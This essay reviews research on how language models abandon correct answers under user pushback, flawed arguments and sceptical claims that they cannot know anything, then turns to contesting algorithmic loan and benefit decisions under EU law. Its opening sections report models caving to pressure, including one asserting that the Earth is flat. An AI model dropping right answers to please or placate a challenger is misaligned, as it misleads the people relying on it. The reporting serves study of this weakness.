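The bluntest objection, "The answer should be C," led models to correct the most errors, but their concessions to it were the weakest evidence that they had been wrong. If a model changes its answer after this objection, the chance that its first answer was wrong rises only from 50% to 55%. Keeping the answer is more informative, because models that did so had been right about 77% of the time.

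The gap between wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned was largest when models were shown the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers when the full objection came as a follow-up, but only 13.4% when it judged the answers side by side. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini was more easily swayed in the side-by-side test.

Wrong reasoning can also persuade AI systems. When the original answer was right, every objection argued for a false one. The systems gave up 16.4% of right answers when a formal follow-up gave only the false answer, 34.3% when it included half of the reasoning, and 45.2% when it included all of it.

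*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change correct answers when no user disagrees with them. After a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option. Models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Reasoning might have helped the models find the flaws in these arguments, but the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes.

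Ten-sentence arguments worked only slightly better on average than single sentences (50.2% against 48.4%). Nikeghbal and colleagues contrast this with Kim and Khashabi's finding that more detailed reasoning is more persuasive. The two results are compatible if giving a reason matters more than the reason's length, because Kim and Khashabi's comparison included objections with no reasoning.

### Starting a new conversation

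A model's own earlier answer also influences how it responds to a challenge. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from another model and a statement of how accurate that model was. Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers hid that choice, even though seeing the choice again gave it no new evidence about where the city is.

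Opposing advice had the reverse effect, lowering the models' confidence by more than the advice's stated accuracy justified. Supporting advice had a weaker influence. In a long conversation, a model may therefore give too much weight to its first answer or to the user's disagreement. Starting a new conversation removes both.

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't remove mistakes that the model has learned. In Tran's experiment, it corrected none of the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Repeated sampling has the same limit. Relevant evidence worked much better. In tests on four small models, adding a retrieved sentence that contained the answer repaired 67–76% of such persistent errors, while a sentence that lacked it repaired at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led some models to abandon many correct answers, so pasting in loosely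 related text can make answers worse.

### Attacking the model's claim to know anything

Some challengers ignore the answer and argue that a language model can't know anything because it only reproduces patterns in text. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used such arguments to challenge claims that hardly anyone disputes, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 in conversations of 20 scripted challenges. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust and others questioned whether the model had any real knowledge, but none offered evidence against the claim.

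All the older models eventually gave in, some of them to appeals to friendship alone. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed to put its training data aside and wrote, "The Earth is flat." Several newer models rejected such appeals but gave in to the sceptical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was "merely distributional weight", then withdrew the claim on that basis.

Sokol and colleagues set a low bar for yielding. They counted a model as yielding if it suspended judgement in just one of five runs, even if it never endorsed the falsehood. They also didn't test people, some of whom might suspend judgement about arithmetic after 20 rounds of philosophical argument.

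Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, measured how often models yield to a single challenge of this kind. In one example, a user cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a model's commitment to avoiding harm is only a story constructed after the fact. Across 90 such challenges, Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave up at least part of its position least often (23.3%) and Ministral 8B most often (86.7%). No model gave up its position completely in more than 12.2% of challenges. These rates are rough, because two people who labelled the same replies agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had yielded.

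If an AI system concedes to an argument from training aims, such as "You only predict text", the concession is not evidence of whether a particular answer is correct, because the argument applies equally to 2 + 2 = 4 and to an invented court case.

### How to word a challenge

Suppose a woman ordered a laptop on 3 March and asks a chatbot for the last day she can return it. The chatbot answers 17 March, 14 days after the order, but she remembers the limit as 30 days.

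If she replied, "No, it should be 2 April," the chatbot might apologise and agree. She would learn very little from that, because models often accept bare assertions whether or not they are true. If it repeated 17 March, that would be slightly better evidence for its answer, but a chatbot that had learned the wrong rule might also repeat it.

It would be better to bring evidence. Before mentioning any doubt, she asks the chatbot to list the facts its answer depends on and where each one came from, which is a simple version of Bui's record. The list includes a 14-day limit that starts on the day of the order. She opens the shop's returns policy and pastes in the sentence "You may return items within 14 days of delivery." She adds that the laptop arrived on 10 March, and asks whether this changes the answer and why. The chatbot now gives 24 March, because the period starts with delivery. Both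 its first answer and her memory were wrong. If she had insisted on 2 April and the chatbot had agreed, she might have sent the laptop back nine days late.

If she still has doubts, she can start a new conversation and leave out her opinion and the earlier exchange. She pastes in the policy, gives the order and delivery dates, and asks, "One person calculates 17 March and another calculates 24 March. Which date fits the policy, and which words decide it?" She doesn't say where either answer came from. She can also repeat the question with the two answers in the opposite order, because research cited by Guo and Cui has found that AI judges sometimes favour an answer for its position.

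A second answer of 24 March would not independently confirm the first, since both relied on the sentence she supplied. Her evidence for that date is the policy and the delivery date, and she can count the days herself. If the AI keeps answering 17 March in the new conversation, she should check the reason it gives. It may cite a line she missed further down the policy, under which the period for electronics starts on the day of the order. That would be a good reason to change her mind. If it gives no reason, she should follow the policy's wording or ask the shop.

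## What should overturn a decision about a person

The laptop buyer can read the shop's policy herself and decide which date to believe, but a rejected loan applicant can't settle the matter alone, because the refusal stands until the bank or a court reverses it. The applicant needs to know what evidence should persuade the bank to change its decision.

### Contestation and recourse

Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Its model puts Ana's chance at 70%, so the bank refuses her a €10,000 loan. She could accept the decision and ask what she would have to change to be approved, which is called recourse. A useful answer might be "Pay off your €2,000 credit card debt and apply again." Or she could argue that the bank is wrong about her and should reverse its decision, which is called contestation.

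She needs different information for each. If the credit card debt belongs to someone else, advice to pay it off doesn't help her, because she needs the bank to correct its records. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that researchers have studied recourse in detail but largely neglected contestation. They suggest this is partly because institutions have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

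### Wrong about the person, or wrong given the features

The refusal could be wrong in two ways. Freiesleben and colleagues call it normatively incorrect if Ana would in fact repay, because the bank aims to lend to people who repay. They call it epistemically incorrect if more than 80% of people with her features, such as her income, age and debts, repay their loans. Write x for her true features, p(x) for the share of people with those features who repay, and τ for the bank's threshold. The epistemically correct decision is then

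approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

The bank can't observe p(x), so it uses a model's estimate. It also has to apply the model to the features in its records, which may differ from Ana's real ones.

A refusal can be right given a person's features even if that person would have repaid. If 1,000 people share Ana's features and 70% of them would repay, the bank's 80% threshold means it refuses them all, including the 700 who would have repaid. The bank accepted such mistakes when it set that threshold. But if 90% of people with Ben's features repay and the bank refuses him because the model estimates 60%, the refusal is wrong given his features, even if he is one of the 10% who would have defaulted.

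Freiesleben and colleagues treat an error about the person as the stronger ground for reversing a decision, but such an error is usually harder to prove. A student accused of cheating may be able to show that she wrote the essay, but Ana can't show today that she will repay a loan over the next five years.

Both standards come from the decision maker, so Ana isn't arguing that 80% is too strict or that banks should lend to people who won't repay. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and an institution committed to its own rules should correct a decision that breaks them. The drawback is that the framework doesn't help someone who objects to the rule itself.

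### What feature-based explanations can show

Ana might ask the bank to explain the model's decision. Three common methods do this by testing how the model's output changes when its inputs change:

- A *counterfactual* describes a similar applicant who would have received the opposite decision, for example "With €1,000 more income, you would have got the loan."
- *LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate for applicants like Ana.
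- *Anchors* looks for a short rule that nearly always produces the same decision among similar applications, such as "The bank refuses anyone who has moved house twice this year."

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can find errors by comparing such explanations with common sense. If LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan improves Ana's chances, the model seems to have learned something wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that even when common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among similar applicants, and it may still be right about Ana.

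They support this with a simple invented model, which is easy to restate in terms of loans. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their real chance of repaying, and the bank lends above 50%. For scores below 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the score. Above that, the estimate falls as the score rises, following the formula 2 − 2 × score. Here are the results for four applicants:

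| Real chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 90% | 20% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant with a 20% chance could be shown the applicant with a 26% chance as a counterfactual. The two are nearly identical, so the bank should treat them alike. One of its decisions must therefore be wrong, but it is the approval of the applicant with the 26% chance. LIME would show the applicants at 60% and 90% that a better score lowers the estimate, which is absurd, yet the bank is right about one of them and wrong about the other.

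Common sense may also be mistaken. A bank can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old with the same finances, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment, so a higher income could correctly lower the estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay.

The case against Anchors is less convincing. Suppose everyone agrees that savings larger than the loan are a sufficient reason to approve it. If Ana has such savings, the refusal is wrong given her features, and the error isn't merely "somewhere nearby". Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this result because its applicant scores 0.55, while the agreed reason covers only scores below 0.5. Their broader point still holds, because the agreed reason and the refusal are enough to make Ana's case without an anchor. But few single facts are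 sufficient reasons, since even a very high salary may not outweigh large debts.

### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting weights. With different random numbers, the bank might have ended up with a model that was just as accurate overall but approved Ana. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set.

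Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 30 would approve Ana and 70 would refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the chance of error by taking the smaller share:

min(30/100, 70/100) = 30%

Either approval or refusal is correct given Ana's features, so either the 70 models that refuse her are wrong or the 30 that approve her are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

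This result depends on several assumptions:

- The bank's model is a random pick from models that the same process could have produced, and the bank has no good reason to prefer it. The bank would have such a reason if its model had predicted more recent repayments better than the others.
- The bank has recorded Ana's features correctly.
- Whoever trains the comparison models does not select them for how they treat Ana. Otherwise her lawyer could keep training models and present only those that approve her.
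- There are enough models. With 100, the true share that would approve her could easily be anywhere from 22% to 40%. With only two, the method often gives zero because both happen to agree. If the true share were 30%, the average estimate from two models would be 21%.

Even if all these assumptions hold, 30% is not a lower bound on the chance that the bank was wrong to *refuse* Ana. It applies to a randomly picked model before anyone knows its decision, and Ana already knows that hers refused her. Imagine 1,000 applicants who each split the models 70 to 30 in favour of refusal, and suppose the majority is right about 900 of them. If the bank picks a model at random for each applicant, these are the expected results:

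| | Refusal is correct | Approval is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 630 | 70 |
| Model approves | 270 | 30 |

The models make 340 mistakes, or 34%, which is consistent with the bound. But 270 of these are approvals, which no applicant will contest, and only 70 of the 700 refusals, or 10%, are wrong. If the majority were right about 600 of the 1,000 applicants, 40% of the refusals would be wrong. Ana can't tell from the 70–30 split alone whether 10% or 40% is closer to the truth.

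The disagreement is still good undercutting evidence. It shows that an arbitrary choice may have decided her application, so the bank should have someone review it. But most of the equally good models would reject her application, so the disagreement doesn't show that the bank should approve it.

The reviewer's next step depends on how far apart the estimates are. If all 100 models put Ana's chance of repaying between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline applicant and a better model might not help much. If the estimates run from 40% to 95%, the training data probably contain little information about people like her, and the bank should collect more information.

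Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all trained on the same data. If the data leave out loans repaid abroad, all 100 models may reject a loan application from a recent immigrant with an excellent repayment record in another country.

### Wrong recorded data

Now suppose the bank has attached a court judgment for unpaid rent to Ana's file, but the judgment is against another woman with the same name. Ana proves this with her date of birth. The bank deletes the judgment and runs the model again, and the estimate rises from 70% to 85%. The bank should now approve the loan.

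This is the hardest of the three grounds for a bank to resist. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are correct, and no real model always does. But the bank relies on the model for every other applicant, so to maintain the refusal it would have to explain why it rejects the model's decision on the corrected data after accepting its decision on the wrong data.

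An error in the data isn't always enough to overturn a decision. If correcting Ana's data had raised the estimate only to 75%, the bank could still have refused her. She therefore needs to see her recorded data and find out what difference a correction would make. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's estimates. They acknowledge that this could expose a company's commercial secrets. Applicants could also use it to learn which false answers would get them a loan, so the bank would still have to ask for proof.

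### Overlooked evidence

Sometimes the data are correct but incomplete. Ana has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month, but the application form had no space for it. Suppose that, among people with her features, those who repay are three times as likely to have such a contract as those who don't. Her odds of repaying then rise from 7:3 to 21:3, a probability of about 88%, which is above the bank's threshold.

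In practice, perhaps nobody knows that the right multiplier is three, because the bank's model has never used job contracts. Ana has to explain why the contract matters, and a person at the bank has to judge her explanation. Similarly, a student accused of cheating might bring her handwritten notes and earlier drafts to her professor. No such review can correct every wrong decision. For example, if Ana would repay only because she is going to win the lottery, she can't offer any evidence of that.

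Freiesleben and colleagues defend this ground by appealing to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of people the bank is wrong about, provided its estimates are accurate. The proof works for a bank that lends when the estimated chance of repayment is above 50%, but not for one that requires 80%.

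For example, suppose a bank estimates that each of 1,000 applicants has an 85% chance of repaying. It approves them all, and 150 default. With new information, the bank instead estimates a 95% chance for 500 of them and a 75% chance for the other 500. It approves the first group, of whom 25 default, and refuses the second, of whom 375 would have repaid. The number of mistakes rises from 150 to 400.

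The bank is still better off. Lending only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as refusing a good customer. If each good customer refused costs one unit, the bank's losses fall from 600 units (150 defaults × 4) to 475 (25 defaults × 4, plus 375 good customers refused). So more evidence reduces the cost of the bank's mistakes but can increase the number of people it wrongly refuses.

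This problem doesn't weaken Ana's case. If the bank considers extra evidence only when someone contests a refusal, the evidence can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse. Each person the bank approves this way has more than an 80% chance of repaying, as long as the reviewer allows for unfavourable facts that applicants may have left out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The framework looks less complete when applied to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax agency wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded they repay benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The process involved officials and strict repayment rules as well as the agency's fraud algorithm.

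All three grounds could have helped a parent whose application the algorithm had flagged, but the agency's secrecy and its closed first stage of review made them hard to use. A parent might have found wrong data, or had evidence that was overlooked, such as a childminder's receipts. If officials had learned that 40 of 100 equally good models would not have flagged the application, they would have had reason to take the flag less seriously.

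The repayment demands are a harder case. Under the agency's rule, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit for that year. A parent who was a few hundred euros short might have to repay €10,000. The demand was correct under that rule, so Freiesleben and colleagues' framework gives the parent no ground to contest it. Parents had to challenge the rule itself, which the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld for years, until October 2019.

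In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax agency €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about nationality. If deleting an applicant's second nationality had removed the fraud label, that would have been strong evidence of discrimination, and discrimination is a sufficient reason to withdraw the label whether or not the prediction was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. Their conclusion that feature-based explanations can't justify overturning a decision therefore applies only to people who claim the decision is inaccurate. For someone who claims discrimination, a counterfactual may be the best evidence.

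### The right to contest in EU law

In the European Union, the main right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

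The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22, because the article doesn't apply if a loan officer considers the model's estimate and then makes a real decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

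In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

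The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how changes to their personal data would have altered the result. This counterfactual would help the customer with recourse, but if Freiesleben and colleagues are right, it would often be only weak grounds for claiming that the decision was inaccurate.

The GDPR arguably gives people rights to much better evidence. The right to express a point of view supports submitting evidence that was overlooked. The right to an explanation could arguably include a way to test how different inputs would change the decision, and a report of how often equally good models disagree. Recital 71 also calls on companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

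Of these proposals, correcting wrong data has strong legal support, because other articles of the GDPR already let people obtain their personal data and have errors fixed. There is much less support for disclosing disagreement among models. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling concerns the procedure that a company actually used, and a company that trained only one model didn't use the other 99. Also, recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

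In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of a set of amendments to EU digital law. One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal would keep the third paragraph's right to contest a decision.

The European Parliament was still considering the data protection proposal on 13 August 2026, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026). The security company usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the likely date of an agreement in the first half of 2027. The current Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a change.

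### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain a decision's main elements and the system's role in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes this as the Act's only right for affected people.

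The right covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes employment, education and law enforcement. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk. The article could therefore help Ana even if a loan officer made the final decision. But it gives her a right only to an explanation, not to have the decision reviewed or reversed.

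Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU did not change that date when it postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems shortly beforehand. The postponement, made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 remained in place for provisions without their own dates, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

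It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. Ana could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

The bank's second argument may be stronger. The European Union also revised Article 111(2), on older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the date when Chapter III applies, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. If the date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system in use in late 2026 is an older system, and none can yet have had a design change that counts. On this reading, Article 86 formally applies but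 binds hardly anyone. Operators of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the designs change, so a benefits claimant might have to wait until then.

Neither the Omnibus nor the FPF timeline resolves this conflict. Someone who wants an explanation in late 2026 should therefore rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated, and mention Article 86 as an additional ground.

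### How institutions respond

People who contest a decision also have to deal with institutions that don't want to change it. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real disputes in areas such as health, education, insurance and policing. They used news reports, official statements and legal documents to trace how each dispute developed, and identified six kinds of response. If Ana's bank used them, they might look like this:

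- *Denying responsibility*: "The credit agency calculated the score."
- *Denying or playing down the harm*: "You can apply to another bank."
- *Restricting contestation*: "You had seven days to appeal."
- *Justifying the algorithm*: "Our model is right 95% of the time."
- *Avoiding scrutiny*: "The model's inputs are a trade secret."
- *Making a strategic concession or delaying*: the bank gives Ana her loan but keeps attaching strangers' court judgments to other people's files.

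Some of these responses may be true without answering the challenge. A model that is right 95% of the time can be wrong about Ana if the bank gave it another woman's court judgment. Secrecy is more harmful because it can keep her from finding the incorrect data, learning what evidence the bank overlooked, or discovering that other models disagree.

Pi and colleagues found that disputes often went through several rounds and successes were often partial or temporary. Outcomes ranged from compensation for one person to changes in the system or in policy, and some disputes achieved little or nothing. Challenges depended on several conditions at once, including whether people could trace a clear harm to the system and had allies and publicity, and whether the institution had a workable alternative. British students had many of these advantages when they forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that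 graded their A-level exams. Even a regulator can fail without the power to enforce its decisions. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, did not pay its GDPR fines, and regulators had difficulty collecting them because the company had no establishment or assets in the EU.

These findings can't show how often challenges succeed. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, prominent cases, which they found partly by searching an incident database for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit". An applicant who quietly got a wrong record corrected would probably not appear, and neither would one who gave up after the first refusal. The public record can also mislead. The researchers initially disagreed about 12 of the 43 cases, mostly because one had found sources that another had missed.

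They advise challengers to document harm early and to frame their complaint as one about procedural rights, not only as a technical dispute. This suits Ana, who would struggle to prove that the model underestimates people like her but can easily show that the bank refused to let her see her data or submit her job contract. They also recommend keeping up pressure after a victory, since an institution may promise a change and not carry it out.

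Individual appeals are a poor way to fix a bad rule. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the design and regulation of AI, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as their example. The experts distinguished challenges by individuals from challenges by groups, and court cases from other channels. They also warned that explanations and appeals achieve little when the policy behind a system conflicts with trustworthy AI. The Dutch repayment rule fits that warning, because a parent could have appealed every demand and lost each time.

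In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that institutions owe people a credible second look, with an impartial reviewer, published deadlines, and the power to correct both the decision and the rule behind it. He cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them clearly and treat people with respect. This is a good reason to offer reviews, but it also means that applicants' satisfaction isn't evidence that decisions are accurate, since a polite reviewer who never changes anything might leave people content with wrong refusals.

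The share of decisions that a bank reverses is also hard to interpret. If reviewers reverse 2% of contested refusals, the original decisions may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving whatever the model returned. The bank could find out by adding fictitious applications with known errors to the reviewers' files, much as Dong and colleagues planted wrong scores among an AI judge's results. It should also include refusals it knows to be correct, to measure how often reviewers reverse correct decisions.
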